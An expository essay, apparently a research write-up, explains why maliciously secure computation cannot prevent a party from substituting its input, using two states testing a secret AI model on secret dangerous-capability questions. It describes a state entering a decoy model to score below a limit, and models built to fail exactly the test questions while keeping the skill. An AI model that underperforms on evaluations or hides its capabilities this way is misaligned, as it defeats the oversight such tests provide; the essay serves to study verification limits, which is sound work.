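# Why maliciously secure computation cannot stop a party from substituting its model input

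## Testing a secret model with secret questions

Secure computation, or multiparty computation (MPC), is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a function of their private data and learn only the result. Andrew Yao introduced the idea in the early 1980s with a toy problem in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The subject stayed mostly theoretical for the next twenty years. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) describes later uses, including Danish farmers bidding for sugar beet contracts without showing their bids to the country's only beet processor, and Estonian researchers comparing tax and education records that privacy law kept apart.

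Another use is testing AI models. A language model consists of an architecture, which is the layout of its calculations, and weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training. Developers keep the weights secret because anyone who has them can run the model. Test writers also want to keep their questions secret, because a model that has seen them during training can score well without having the skill being tested. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which estimated that researchers had leaked 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks to closed models by evaluating those models.

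*Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) begins with car emissions tests. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engines ran differently during an emissions test than on the road. According to some reports, Fiat's emission controls switched off after 22 minutes of driving, when the German test lasted 20. The paper contains a short proof that the problem is general. For any finite list of questions, a model that stores the right answers to those questions and answers all others wrongly gets a perfect score but is useless. The reverse construction matters more for a test of dangerous skills. A developer who knows the questions can build a model that fails exactly those questions and keeps the skill everywhere else.

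### Two states and a limit of 40%

Suppose that state A is the model owner and state B is the test owner, with 1,000 secret questions on some dangerous skill. The two have agreed that a score above 40% breaches a limit. A's real model would answer 610 of the questions correctly, a score of 61%. A also holds a weaker model that would answer 220 correctly, a score of 22%. B knows neither score.

The obvious ways to run the test all require trust that rival states may lack. If A runs it on its own computers, A sees the questions and can train against them before the next round. If B runs it, B gets the weights. A neutral third party could hold both the weights and the questions. Rajore and colleagues' testing platform includes that option and another that uses a protected chip to shield the model and the questions from everyone outside it. But A and B would have to agree on the third party or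 the maker of the chip.

Secure computation needs neither. The parties begin by writing the test as a function. Call the weights *w*, the questions *x*₁ to *x*₁₀₀₀ and the right answers *l*₁ to *l*₁₀₀₀. For each question let *z*ᵢ be 1 if the model with weights *w* answers *x*ᵢ with *l*ᵢ, and 0 if it does not. Then

f(model, questions) = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*₁₀₀₀) / 1000.

B's input is the questions and their correct answers. A's input is only the weights, because protocols of this kind usually assume that both sides know the architecture. The function returns only the score, not the weights, the answers, or a list of the questions the model got wrong.

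Even a bare score can leak something about the questions if the parties repeat the test often, because A could enter slightly altered models and watch how the score changes. Buchsbaum and colleagues limit this leak by adding random noise to the score and then returning only "pass" or "fail". A set of *n* test items can then judge roughly *n*² models before it stops being reliable, though some models close to the pass threshold get the wrong verdict. The leak from a single test hardly matters, so the example keeps the plain score.

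### What the parties can rely on

*Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) lists the properties a secure protocol should have. Three of them are directly relevant to A and B.

Privacy means that neither side learns more than it can infer from the output. B can draw conclusions from the number 61 or 22, but the messages the two sides exchange give it no further information.

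Correctness means that the score B receives is the value of f on the inputs the parties entered. If A enters a model that scores 61%, A cannot alter the messages so that B receives 39%.

Independence of inputs means that each side must choose its input without using the other's. Privacy alone does not guarantee this, because under some encryption schemes a bidder can turn a rival's encrypted bid of $100 into a valid encrypted bid of $101 without reading it. A protocol with independent inputs prevents this, so A cannot shape its model around B's encrypted questions. Likewise, B can write a very hard test but cannot tailor it to the weights A has just entered.

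Two-party protocols generally cannot guarantee that both sides get the result. Either party can quit early, and a dishonest one can collect its own output and quit before the other has received anything. This weakness is tolerable in arms control, because a state that quits a test invites the suspicion it wanted to avoid.

Whether the guarantees hold depends on how badly a party is prepared to behave. Cryptographers sort the possibilities into three types of adversary:

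- A semi-honest adversary follows every instruction in the protocol but studies the messages it receives, hoping to extract something it should not know.
- A malicious adversary does whatever it likes. It may send false values, skip steps or stop halfway.
- A covert adversary is willing to cheat but wants to avoid detection.

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) introduced the covert type of adversary with business, political and diplomatic settings in mind, where the embarrassment of being caught is enough to deter cheating. Aumann and Lindell define cheating as achieving something that would be impossible if a trusted outsider did the calculation for everyone. A protocol with covert security detects any attempt to cheat with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor ε. A cheater who escapes detection may get everything, including the other side's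 secrets.

Their protocol shows where such a probability comes from. One party prepares ℓ scrambled copies of the calculation. The other picks all but one at random, has them opened, checks them, and uses the copy that remains. A party that has doctored a single copy gets away with it only if that copy happens to be the one left over, which gives a detection rate of 1 − 1/ℓ. A separate attack on the input bits calls for a further defence, in which the protocol splits each bit into *m* random pieces. The two together give

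ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−*m*)).

With ℓ and *m* both at 3, the chance of detection is one half. Raising both to 10 brings it to about 90%.

Stronger security guarantees slow computation down. The fastest systems assume semi-honest parties, and even those are slow. In 2024, Rajore and colleagues measured Llama2-7B, an open language model with seven billion weights, at 0.05 seconds per test item in the clear and about 12 seconds under secure computation. At that rate, B's 1,000 questions would take a little under three and a half hours instead of about a minute, and the two machines would exchange about 39 terabytes of data. In 2018, Buchsbaum and colleagues tried malicious security on a much smaller lending model made of 32 decision trees. It took 15.4 seconds to assess one customer on three servers, of which at most one could be dishonest. These protocols have become much faster, though. Evans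 and colleagues report that one run of AES, a widely used cipher, took 3.3 seconds with the best semi-honest protocol of 2010 and 16.6 milliseconds with a malicious-secure one eight years later.

Two rival states have little reason to expect each other to behave well, so suppose A and B use the strongest of these guarantees, malicious security.

### The tools

Secret sharing lets the parties calculate with numbers that neither can see. Suppose one of A's weights is 7, and all arithmetic wraps around at 101, so that 101 counts as 0. A draws a random number, say 64, keeps it, and gives B 44. The two pieces add up to 108, which wraps around to 7. B can't learn anything about the weight from 44 alone, since every possible weight is equally compatible with it. If the parties also hold pieces of a second number, each can add its own two pieces, and the results are pieces of the sum. The parties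 can multiply too, but they have to exchange messages to do it. Most of the work in a neural network is addition and multiplication, so the parties can run the whole model on pieces and combine them only for the final score.

Plain shares leave an opening for a malicious party, who could announce 65 at the end instead of 64 and shift the result. Authenticated shares close it with a secret tag. In one version that Evans and colleagues explain, whoever holds a piece *x* also holds a tag

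*t* = *K* + Δ·*x*,

where *K* and Δ are random numbers known only to the other party. To pass off a false piece *x*′, the holder would need the matching tag *t*′ = *K* + Δ·*x*′. Subtracting one equation from the other gives Δ = (*t* − *t*′)/(*x* − *x*′), so anyone able to forge a tag could also calculate Δ. Nothing the holder has seen gives any information about Δ, which leaves guessing, and designers typically draw Δ from a range of at least 2¹²⁸ numbers. If the other party uses the same Δ throughout, the tags add up just as the pieces do, and the check still works at the end of a long calculation.

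A hash function turns a file of any length into a short digest of fixed length. The common function SHA-256 produces a digest of 256 bits. *Hash Functions*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, lists the properties that an approved function should have. The most important here is collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. It should also be infeasible to find an input that produces a randomly chosen digest.

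Hash functions make it easy to build commitments, which fix a piece of data without revealing it. To commit to the weights *w*, A picks a long random string *r* and publishes the digest of *w* and *r* together. To open the commitment, A reveals both, and anyone can recompute the digest. The commitment is binding if A cannot later open it to different weights, and hiding if it reveals nothing about the weights. Collision resistance makes it binding. The random string is needed for hiding, because without it B could hash every model it suspected A of using and look for a match.

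A digital signature ties a message to whoever signed it. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone else can check it with the matching public key. Dang, Lichtinger and colleagues, in *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard*, say that signatures are used to detect unauthorised changes to data and to authenticate the signatory. The usual security requirement is that even an attacker who has collected many signed messages should be unable to produce a valid signature on a new one.

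A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives three conditions: an honest prover can always convince an honest verifier of a true statement, no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false one, and the verifier learns only that the statement is true. In practice, the second condition often holds only against provers with limited computing power. The statement can be complex; for example, A could prove that it knows weights that match a published commitment and produce a particular answer to a particular question, without revealing the weights.

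### A correct score of 22%

On the day of the test, A enters the weaker model. It splits the weights into shares with valid tags, as the protocol prescribes, and follows every later step. B checks each message and finds nothing wrong. The tags would have exposed A if it had altered a share along the way, but A used the same weights it supplied at the start.

This move is called input substitution, and the weaker model is a decoy. Companies, as well as states, can substitute models. Balan and colleagues point out that customers who reach a model over the internet cannot tell which one is answering them, so a company can charge for its best model and serve a cheaper one. Rajore and colleagues warn that a benchmark's owner could similarly show good questions to an auditor and then use poor ones in the evaluation.

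Every guarantee held for A and B. B saw none of the weights, and A saw none of the questions. A chose the decoy without using B's input. The score of 22% is the correct value of f for the model A entered, and it is well below the limit. A never entered the model that would have scored 61%, so B learned nothing about it.

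## What the definition of malicious security permits

A's decoy left every guarantee intact because of how cryptographers define security. Lindell and Pinkas give two reasons for not defining it as a list of required properties, such as privacy and correctness. A list might omit something important, since a voting system and an auction need different properties. A good definition should also make it easy to see that it covers every possible attack.

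The standard definition of malicious security compares a real protocol with an imaginary setting that has an incorruptible trusted party. In that setting, A and B each give the trusted party their input in private, and it computes the function and returns the results. Cryptographers call this trusted party the ideal functionality. The real protocol, in which A and B have only each other, is secure if a cheater can do no more harm in it than in the imaginary setting. The definition therefore doesn't guarantee protection against anything a cheater could do even with the trusted party in place.

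### The ideal execution

Lindell and Pinkas describe the imaginary setting step by step for two parties, one honest and the other "corrupted", meaning controlled by an adversary. In their notation, the parties start with inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the trusted party receives *w*₁ and *w*₂. In the example, A is the corrupted party, *x*₁ is the whole model that would score 61%, and *x*₂ is B's whole list of questions and answers.

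1. A holds *x*₁ and B holds *x*₂. A may also have some side information *z*, such as an intelligence report on the topics B is likely to test.
2. B sends its real input, so *w*₂ = *x*₂. A can send *x*₁, the word "abort", or any other value of the same length as *x*₁. It can base the choice on *x*₁ and *z*, which is all it knows so far.
3. If the trusted party receives "abort", it tells both sides and stops. Otherwise it computes A's result, f₁(*w*₁, *w*₂), and B's result, f₂(*w*₁, *w*₂), and gives A its result first.
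4. A replies "continue" or "abort". B then gets either its result or the word "abort".
5. B reports whatever it received. A can output anything it is able to compute from *x*₁, *z* and its own result.

Substitution happens in step 2, where *w*₁ need not equal *x*₁. If A sends the weaker model, the trusted party computes f(*w*₁, *x*₂) = 0.22 instead of f(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 0.61, the number B wanted. The trusted party has no copy of *x*₁ to compare with *w*₁. The only restriction on A is the length of its input. If the agreed architecture has seven billion weights, A has to send seven billion numbers, but it can choose them freely.

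*Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* (Canetti, 2000) divides the ideal process into three steps and calls the first "input substitution". The paper skips this step only for passive adversaries, its term for semi-honest ones.

Lindell (2017) explains in *How To Simulate It* that in the semi-honest setting the parties use their actual inputs by assumption, so the correct output is f(*x*₁, *x*₂). Semi-honest protocols do not enforce this assumption. Malicious security drops it but does not add a check that the parties use their actual inputs.

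### The definition in symbols

Let π be the protocol. Let *R* be any efficient program that attacks π from A's position, and let *S* be an efficient program that plays A's part in the ideal execution. Each execution ends with a pair of outputs, one from B and one from the attacker. Call the pair REAL when the parties run π and IDEAL when the trusted party does the work. The protocol is secure if for every *R* there is an *S* such that, for all inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ of equal length and all side information *z*,

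IDEAL(f, *S*(*z*); *n*, *x*₁, *x*₂) ≈ REAL(π, *R*(*z*); *n*, *x*₁, *x*₂).

The same must hold with B as the corrupted party. The number *n* is the security parameter, which sets the length of the cryptographic keys. The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart. More exactly, for every efficient test *D* that outputs 0 or 1,

|Pr[*D*(IDEAL) = 1] − Pr[*D*(REAL) = 1]| < μ(*n*),

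where μ is a negligible function, one that eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in *n*.

If an attacker can achieve something against the real protocol, some attacker could also have achieved it against the trusted party. The pair includes both the attacker's output and B's, so the condition covers what A learns and what B ends up believing.

The decoy passes this test. Let *R* be a program that follows π exactly but runs it on the 22% model. The matching *S* sends the 22% model to the trusted party, replies "continue", and imitates the messages A would have seen. B outputs 0.22 on both sides of the equation. A protocol can therefore meet the definition and still let A enter the decoy.

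### Three acts that the definition allows

Lindell and Pinkas list three things a malicious party can always do when there is no honest majority, as in any two-party protocol: refuse to take part, substitute its input, and abort early. Since no protocol can prevent these acts, cryptographers allow them in the ideal execution. Otherwise no protocol would satisfy the definition.

B notices at once if A refuses to take part or aborts. After a substitution, B has a number that looks like any other.

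Lindell and Pinkas call the free choice of input "arguably, a legitimate strategy". That seems right for an auction, because a bid is whatever the bidder decides to offer. It is less convincing when the input is supposed to be a fact. Suppose two people want to find out who earns more without revealing their salaries. One of them enters the highest salary the system accepts and then follows the protocol honestly. The protocol correctly compares the two numbers entered and outputs that this person earns more. A model test is more like the salary comparison than the auction, since B wants to know about a model that already exists.

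Another of Lindell and Pinkas's examples is closer to AI. An online shop has an algorithm that builds a personal catalogue from a customer's purchase history. The shop and the customer could run it under secure computation, and the shop would learn nothing about the history. But the algorithm is the shop's private input, so the shop can enter one that charges higher prices to people who rarely compare offers. They propose making the algorithm public. A can't publish its weights without giving up the secrecy it sought from secure computation.

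They also conclude from the example that users should ask, before choosing a protocol, whether a trusted party computing the same function would solve their problem. It would not for A and B, because if A gave the trusted party the weaker model, the trusted party would report 22%.

### Which input the theorem is about

When a party can enter any input, it is not obvious what counts as a "correct" result. Lindell argues in his tutorial that a result should not count as correct merely because some input of the corrupted party would have produced it. That input might be practically impossible to find, or it might be easy to find only for someone who already knew the honest party's data.

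For a model test, that definition would rule out almost nothing. For any number from 0 to 1,000, a large enough model could store the answers to exactly that many of B's questions and fail the rest, so A could announce any score and it would count as correct. Under the ideal/real definition, A has to hand over a model before it learns anything from B, and the score is correct only if it is that model's score.

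A real protocol has no trusted party to receive A's model, only the messages A sends. A security proof must show that these messages determine one particular input. Finding that input is part of the job of the simulator, *S*. It runs the attacking program *R*, plays the other side of the protocol against it, works out which input *R* is using, and passes that input to the trusted party. Lindell calls this step extraction, and the value the simulator recovers is the effective input.

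Secret sharing is a simple example of how extraction can work. Suppose A enters the weight 7 by keeping 64 and giving B 44, with arithmetic that wraps around at 101. To get a tag for its own piece, A has to enter the 64 into a smaller protocol that issues tags. In the proof, the simulator replaces both B and the smaller protocol, so it receives both 44 and 64 and adds them to get 7. If A had given B 46 instead, the simulator would have recovered 9, and the computation would have used 9 as the weight, whatever A's real model has in that position.

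Extraction can be harder than this. Lindell gives the example of oblivious transfer, a small protocol that many larger ones use to bring in private data. A sender holds two messages, *m*₀ and *m*₁. The receiver chooses one and learns nothing about the other, and the sender doesn't learn which one the receiver chose. If the sender cheats, the simulator plays the receiver, but it has to extract both messages because it must send both to the trusted party.

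Running the cheating sender twice, picking *m*₀ the first time and *m*₁ the second, fails because the two runs may produce messages from different pairs. A sender can make its messages depend on everything it has received so far.

Lindell's solution needs only one run. It changes the numbers that the receiver sends at the start. An honest receiver takes a public number *g*₀, picks secret exponents *y* and α, and computes

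*g*₁ = *g*₀^*y*, *h*₀ = *g*₀^α, *h*₁ = *g*₁^(α+1).

The "+1" in the last exponent ensures that the receiver can recover only one message. The simulator leaves it out and sends *h*₁ = *g*₁^α. The protocol also requires the receiver to prove that it included the "+1", but the simulator controls that proof and can fake it. It then picks a third secret exponent, *r*, and continues like an honest receiver that wants *m*₀. The sender replies with two pairs of numbers, (*u*₀, *c*₀) and (*u*₁, *c*₁), and the simulator computes

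*m*₀ = *c*₀ / *u*₀^*r* and *m*₁ = *c*₁ / *u*₁^(*r*/*y*).

The sender can't detect the missing "+1" if the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, a problem about exponents, is as hard as cryptographers believe.

In both cases the simulator recovers whatever input the cheater's messages encode. In a theorem that a protocol computes f correctly "on the parties' inputs", the cheater's input is this recovered value. For A on the day of the test, it is the 22% model.

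### What the definition rules out

In the lecture notes *Malicious Security*, Heath (2025) limits the adversary in the ideal execution to choosing its own input and deciding whether to abort.

A cannot change models during the test, because the trusted party receives *w*₁ once and uses it for all 1,000 questions. A cannot answer the harmless questions with its strong model and the dangerous ones with its weak model unless it builds both behaviours into a single set of weights.

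A also cannot use different models for different parties in the same run. If a third state, C, joins the test and also receives a score, B's and C's scores are for the same model, because the trusted party computes every result from the same list of inputs.

A also cannot alter the score itself, because B's output would then differ between the real protocol and the ideal execution, and a test *D* could distinguish the two.

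Finally, A cannot wait to see B's input before it chooses its own. Canetti gives a small example of why this needs a careful definition. Alice and Bob each hold one bit and want to know whether the bits differ. Alice sends her bit to Bob, and Bob announces the answer. This protocol leaks nothing that should stay secret, because each of them could work out the other's bit from the answer anyway. The answer is also always correct for some bit that Bob might have held. But Bob can produce either answer by choosing his bit after he sees Alice's. In the ideal execution, he would have to send his bit before seeing hers.

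Heath uses a similar protocol to show how a commitment solves this problem. Alice and Bob want to toss a coin, so each picks a random bit, and the result is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. If Alice goes first, Bob can copy her bit to make the result 0. If Alice instead masks her bit with a second random bit and reveals the mask only after Bob has answered, she can cheat by lying about the mask. But if she commits to her bit, she can't change it later, and Bob can't read it before he picks his own.

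Even in the repaired protocol, Alice doesn't have to pick her bit at random and could use 0 every time. This does no harm, because Bob's random bit makes the result random whatever she chose. In the model test, nothing cancels out A's choice of model, including B's questions, so the score depends directly on what A enters.

These protections also apply only within a single run. Lindell and Pinkas note that when a larger protocol calls on the trusted party several times, the trusted party keeps no record between calls. A could enter the decoy in B's test on Monday and its real model in C's test on Tuesday, and neither computation would contain any trace of the switch.

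### The commitment inside the GMW compiler

In 1987 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published a general method for turning a protocol with semi-honest security into one with malicious security. Cryptographers call it the GMW compiler. It starts by making each party commit to its input, which sounds like exactly what B needs. Lindell (2003), in *Parallel Coin-Tossing and Constant-Round Secure Two-Party Computation*, describes its three phases:

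1. Input commitment: each party sends a commitment to its input and proves in zero knowledge that it knows the committed value.
2. Coin generation: the parties toss coins together, so that each ends up with a secret random string and a commitment to the other's string.
3. Protocol emulation: the parties run the original protocol, and each sender proves in zero knowledge that every message is the one the protocol prescribes.

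The proofs in the third phase are possible because a party's next message depends only on its input, its random string and the messages it has received. B holds commitments to A's input and random string, and it has seen the messages. A can therefore prove that it knows an input and a random string that match the commitments and produce the message it sends.

If A commits to the 22% model, that statement is true for every message A sends, so all its proofs verify. To switch to another model halfway, A would have to prove something false. The compiler therefore forces A to use the same model throughout, but does not restrict which model A commits to.

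The underlying reason, given in Lindell's 2003 paper, is that a party can be made to follow a protocol only relative to a given input and random string. The compiler requires every random string to be equally likely, and B helps enforce this by contributing to the coin tosses. The compiler has no similar requirement for the input because nothing in the protocol describes A's real model, so it works with whatever A commits to. A makes this commitment on the day of the test, after deciding which model to enter.

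### Why the threat of being caught does not help

Covert security would not expose A's substitution, even though its reliance on fear of exposure might seem to suit rival states. It exposes only cheating in Aumann and Lindell's sense, meaning a gain that the ideal execution rules out. They give the example of a party that uses computer-generated pseudorandom numbers where the protocol calls for truly random ones, which disobeys the instructions but is not cheating. A did not even disobey the instructions, and it gained only what the ideal execution allows.

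One version of Aumann and Lindell's definition explicitly separates cheating from input substitution. The adversary can send the trusted party a special message, "cheat", in place of an input. The trusted party then gives the adversary all of the honest party's data. With probability ε, it also announces that someone has cheated. Otherwise it stays silent and lets the adversary dictate the honest party's result. The adversary can instead send a different input of the same length, which triggers no announcement.

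Their weakest version leads to the same conclusion by way of an inequality. For every efficient test *D*, it requires that

Pr[B reports that A cheated] ≥ ε · |Pr[*D*(IDEAL) = 1] − Pr[*D*(REAL) = 1]| − μ(*n*).

When A enters a decoy, the simulator can send the same decoy to the trusted party, so the difference inside the vertical bars is negligible. The guaranteed chance of detection is therefore about zero, even if ε is 1.

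A stricter protocol that also reported substitution, as B might want, would violate Aumann and Lindell's requirement that a protocol almost never accuse an honest party. Without that requirement, a party caught cheating could blame a fault in the protocol. An honest state that owned nothing better than the 22% model would send the same kind of messages as A, so a protocol that accused A would accuse that state too.

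Quitting is easier to punish than substituting an input. Aumann and Lindell's basic definitions allow a protocol to treat a party that stops partway through as a cheat. Aumann and Lindell accept that computers crash, but argue that this is a weak excuse because each party can save its progress to disk and resume.

Suppose a false pass is worth *G* to A, exposure would do it harm *P*, and a failed attempt gains it nothing. A gains on average from tampering with the calculation only if (1 − ε)*G* > ε*P*. With ε at 90%, *G* would have to be more than nine times as large as *P*. Entering a decoy model carries no such risk, so A gains from it whenever *G* is above zero. Raising ε makes tampering less attractive but does not affect substitution. Only someone outside the protocol, such as a defector who knows which model A entered, could expose the substitution.

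## Why no protocol can detect the substitution unaided

The standard definition permits A's decoy, and even a protocol that does more than the standard requires cannot detect it if B's only evidence is the run itself. *SoK* (2025), a survey of secure computation protocols, explains that malicious-secure protocols make each party prove that its behaviour matches an honest party's. A's behaviour did match, so this proof does not reveal the decoy.

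### The proof

Let *x* be A's real model, which would score 61%, and let *x*′ be the decoy, which scores 22%. Let *P* be the program the protocol prescribes for A. B's view is everything B has by the end of a run: A's messages, B's own questions and random numbers, and any keys or other data from before the run.

Now compare two runs. In one, an honest state whose real model is *x*′ runs *P* on *x*′. In the other, A has *x* but runs *P* on *x*′. Both runs use the same program on the same input, draw random numbers in the same way and face the same B. Therefore

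View(A has *x*, runs *P* on *x*′) = View(A has *x*′, runs *P* on *x*′).

The equals sign means that every possible view has exactly the same probability in both runs. In the run on the left-hand side, A has *x* on its disks but never uses it in the calculation.

After the run, B applies some rule to its view and either accepts the test as genuine or rejects it. (Whether the score breaches the 40% limit is a separate matter.) Suppose the rule accepts honest runs with probability at least *c*. Since the views are the same, B accepts the substitution with probability at least *c* too, so

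Pr[B rejects the substitution] ≤ 1 − *c*.

Suppose crashes and network faults spoil one honest run in 1,000, so *c* is 0.999. B then rejects the decoy at most 0.1% of the time, and only because of a crash or network fault. If B adopts a stricter rule, such as rejecting every score below 30%, it catches the decoy every time but also rejects every honest state whose best model scores 22%. Any rule that catches 90% of decoys like A's also rejects 90% of the honest states that really have such a model.

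The proof in this form, with the bound 1 − *c* and the premises set out below, is a reconstruction, but its parts are old. In *Foundations of Secure Interactive Computing* (1991), Beaver asked what happens if a player receives one input but behaves "properly" as though it had received another. He answered by comparing protocols to a trusted host, which a player can deceive in the same way. In *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (2004), Halpern and Teague state without formal proof that nobody can force a party to use its true input, because it can run the protocol correctly on a different one.

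Distributed computing has a published argument with the same structure, about processes that have to agree on a value although some of them may be faulty. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) describes a process *P*₁ that hears from *P*₂ but not from *P*₃. Either *P*₂ is honest and *P*₃ has failed, or *P*₂ is faulty but behaving correctly and *P*₃ is honest but slow. *P*₁ can't tell these cases apart, so it has to settle on a value that would be acceptable in both. B can't tell its two cases apart either, but no verdict on A would be right in both.

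### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on three premises:

1. Nothing that B holds, and nothing set up before the run, depends on A's real model.
2. The decoy is a model that some honest party could have entered.
3. A is able to run the prescribed program on the decoy.

If B had outside evidence about A's real model, B's view could differ between the two runs. If no honest party could have entered the decoy, B could reject it without rejecting an honest party, and *c* would not limit how often B rejected the decoy. And if A could not run *P* on the decoy, the second run could not happen.

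Outside evidence can be better or worse, and the bound changes with its quality. Let δ be the most that A's real model can change the probability of anything in B's evidence. Then

Pr[B rejects the substitution] ≤ 1 − *c* + δ.

Suppose B has an informer in A's laboratory who reports "strong model" 70% of the time when A has the 61% model and 20% of the time when A has only the 22% model, so δ is 0.5. If B rejects whenever the informer reports a strong model and the score is low, it catches 70% of decoys and wrongly rejects 20% of honest weak states. With *c* at 0.8, the bound is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so B cannot do better. The improvement comes entirely from the informer, not from the cryptography.

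The argument assumes that an honest party could have entered the decoy, which excludes only crude substitutions. *Enforcing Input Correctness via Certification in Garbled Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Blanton and Bayatbabolghani, 2017) distinguishes ill-formed inputs, which a protocol can detect at the start, from well-formed but deceptive ones, for which the standard definitions give no guarantee. If A entered a photograph instead of weights, or six billion numbers instead of seven billion, B could refuse the run. But the 22% model has the right format and number of weights, and it answers questions as a language model should.

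To substitute its input, A needs a decoy model to run the program on. A state that can train a strong model can usually get a weak one, so A can usually find a decoy that lowers its score. Raising the score is harder. If A's best model scores 61% and A wants B to see 80%, it needs a model that scores 80%. It has none of its own, though it could borrow one from an ally.

A score of 61% shows that A has access to at least one model that good. But B's limit applies to the strongest model A has, and a score of 22% for one model doesn't show how strong any others are.

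### Improvements that leave the premises standing

Questioning A for longer doesn't help B detect the substitution. B could add rounds to the protocol, send surprise challenges, or make each question depend on the previous answers. But *P* specifies how A should respond to any of these, and A computes every response from *x*′, so the extra rounds only give B more information about *x*′. *Towards a General Theory of Non-Cooperative Computation*, by McGrew, Porter and Shoham, gives a related game-theoretic result for parties who exchange messages with a trusted centre over as many rounds as they like. If some such scheme leads everyone to the correct answer, so does a scheme in which each party states its true input once and accepts the centre's reply. Extra rounds therefore can't give a party a reason to be truthful that it would otherwise lack.

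Adding more honest parties would not reveal the substitution either. Suppose A splits its weights among 100 servers, 99 of them run by states that B trusts. If those 99 pooled everything they had, they might be able to reconstruct the weights A entered, but those would be the weights of *x*′. Honest parties do help in the problem that Civit and colleagues study. They prove that processes can reach only trivial agreements when a third or more of them may be faulty, and that useful agreements become possible below that level. The honest processes there have their own proposals, so the group can reach a sensible decision whatever the faulty ones propose. In the model test, the states running the other 99 servers have no information about A's model to compare with what A entered.

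Stronger cryptography doesn't help because the proof never assumes that any cryptography is weak. The two views are identical, so even unlimited computing power would not separate them. Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2012), in *Information-Theoretically Secure Three-Party Computation with One Corrupted Party*, work with security of this absolute kind. Alice has *X*, Bob has *Y*, and Charlie wants to know f(*X*, *Y*). If Alice cheats and ends up with some output *U*, their conditions require that there be an input *X̄* for which

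I(*U*, *X̄*; *Y* | *X*) = 0 and Pr[Charlie receives f(*X̄*, *Y*)] = 1.

In the first condition, I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The condition requires it to be zero, so neither Alice's output nor the input she used can reflect anything about *Y* that she couldn't have known from *X*. The second condition guarantees that Charlie gets the right answer for *X̄*, but neither condition requires *X̄* to equal *X*.

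Quantum messages don't help either, because *P* run on *x*′ would send the same quantum states whatever else A had stored. *Quantum And Relativistic Protocols For Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2009) distinguishes a trusted party that extracts each participant's correct input from data, so nobody can lie about it, from one that works with whatever the participants send, as in the standard definition. B wants the first kind, but a protocol made only of messages can't retrieve *x* from A's data centre.

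Protected chips can enforce more of the protocol, but they run into the same limit. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), trusted modules generate a random mask *r*, and the input's owner supplies the difference ε between its input and the mask. The modules then recover

*x*\* = *r* + ε

and stop the computation if *x*\* lies outside the range the parties have declared. Both modules use the same ε, so the owner can't give them different inputs. All of this concerns *x*\*, the value the owner chose to supply. The design needs an extra step for model weights that someone has approved in advance: the loading software has to hash exactly the bytes it passes on, because a hash that the host merely declares might belong to another file. That step is useful because the approval came before the run and gives the other parties something to compare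 the weights with.

Finally, B could hire an auditor to examine the transcript. Even with all the simulator's powers, the auditor would recover only A's effective input, the 22% model. It might not recover even that, because *Computer-aided proofs for multiparty computation with active security* (2018) notes that extraction need only narrow the input down to those that would lead to the same output. Even if A handed over its random numbers and the auditor replayed the run, every message would match. The auditor might find *x* by inspecting A's computers, but that would be evidence from outside the protocol.

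Every remedy has to break at least one premise. A condition on the input, such as a minimum accuracy, leaves fewer decoys that an honest party could have entered. An earlier declaration with a commitment attached gives B something that depends on A's real model. Requiring someone else's signature on the model prevents A from running the program on an unsigned one.

### Inputs that are choices and inputs that are reports

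Many cryptographers would say that the protocol shouldn't be expected to prevent A's substitution. Wang and colleagues, for example, do not count a changed input as a security weakness, because a trusted party could not stop it either. This is fair as a claim about protocols, but it doesn't mean the parties should be satisfied with the result.

Halpern and Teague separate the two issues with two examples. In an election, a person's vote is, almost by definition, whatever that person says it is, so saying "yes" is itself the choice. When a senator asks colleagues how they intend to vote on a bill, to find out whether it will pass, a "yes" is a report of intention, and the colleague may later vote differently.

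Inputs differ in whether something outside the computation can make them wrong. Ballots and auction bids have no earlier original to match. The 2009 work on quantum protocols uses a bank balance to illustrate a correct input, and a balance can be wrong because the account holds a certain amount regardless of what its owner types.

A's model is like the bank balance, because A can still use the 61% model after the test, whatever model it entered. Those uses are the reason for the limit.

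For some tests of AI models, the input is a choice. A company that invites a customer to test a model before buying it may pick any of its models for the test. If the company adds that it will deliver the same model, the test becomes a report, because delivering a different model would prove it wrong. The algorithm and the protocol are the same in both cases. Only the claim attached to the result differs, and secure computation cannot check that claim.

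Research papers often assume this problem away, which is reasonable if the reader notices. For instance, *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) assumes that data owners provide well-formed inputs and excludes attacks in which they forge data to make the protocol reveal private information. It notes that related work does the same. Hospitals pooling their records may deserve that trust, but a state facing a limit on dangerous skills has a motive to substitute its input that a hospital lacks.

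### Whether self-interest would produce the truth

B may not need to detect lies if A has no reason to tell them. Zhang and colleagues list game theory among the tools that researchers have used to encourage truthful inputs. The founding work is Shoham and Tennenholtz's *Non-cooperative computation* (2005). In their model, each party tells a trusted centre its input, truthfully or not, and the centre computes the function and announces the result to everyone. Each party cares most about learning the correct result (correctness), and secondarily prefers that the others don't learn it (exclusivity). Shoham and Tennenholtz give the example of several biologists who have each deciphered part of a genome. Each wants the full sequence in order to publish it, and would rather be the only author.

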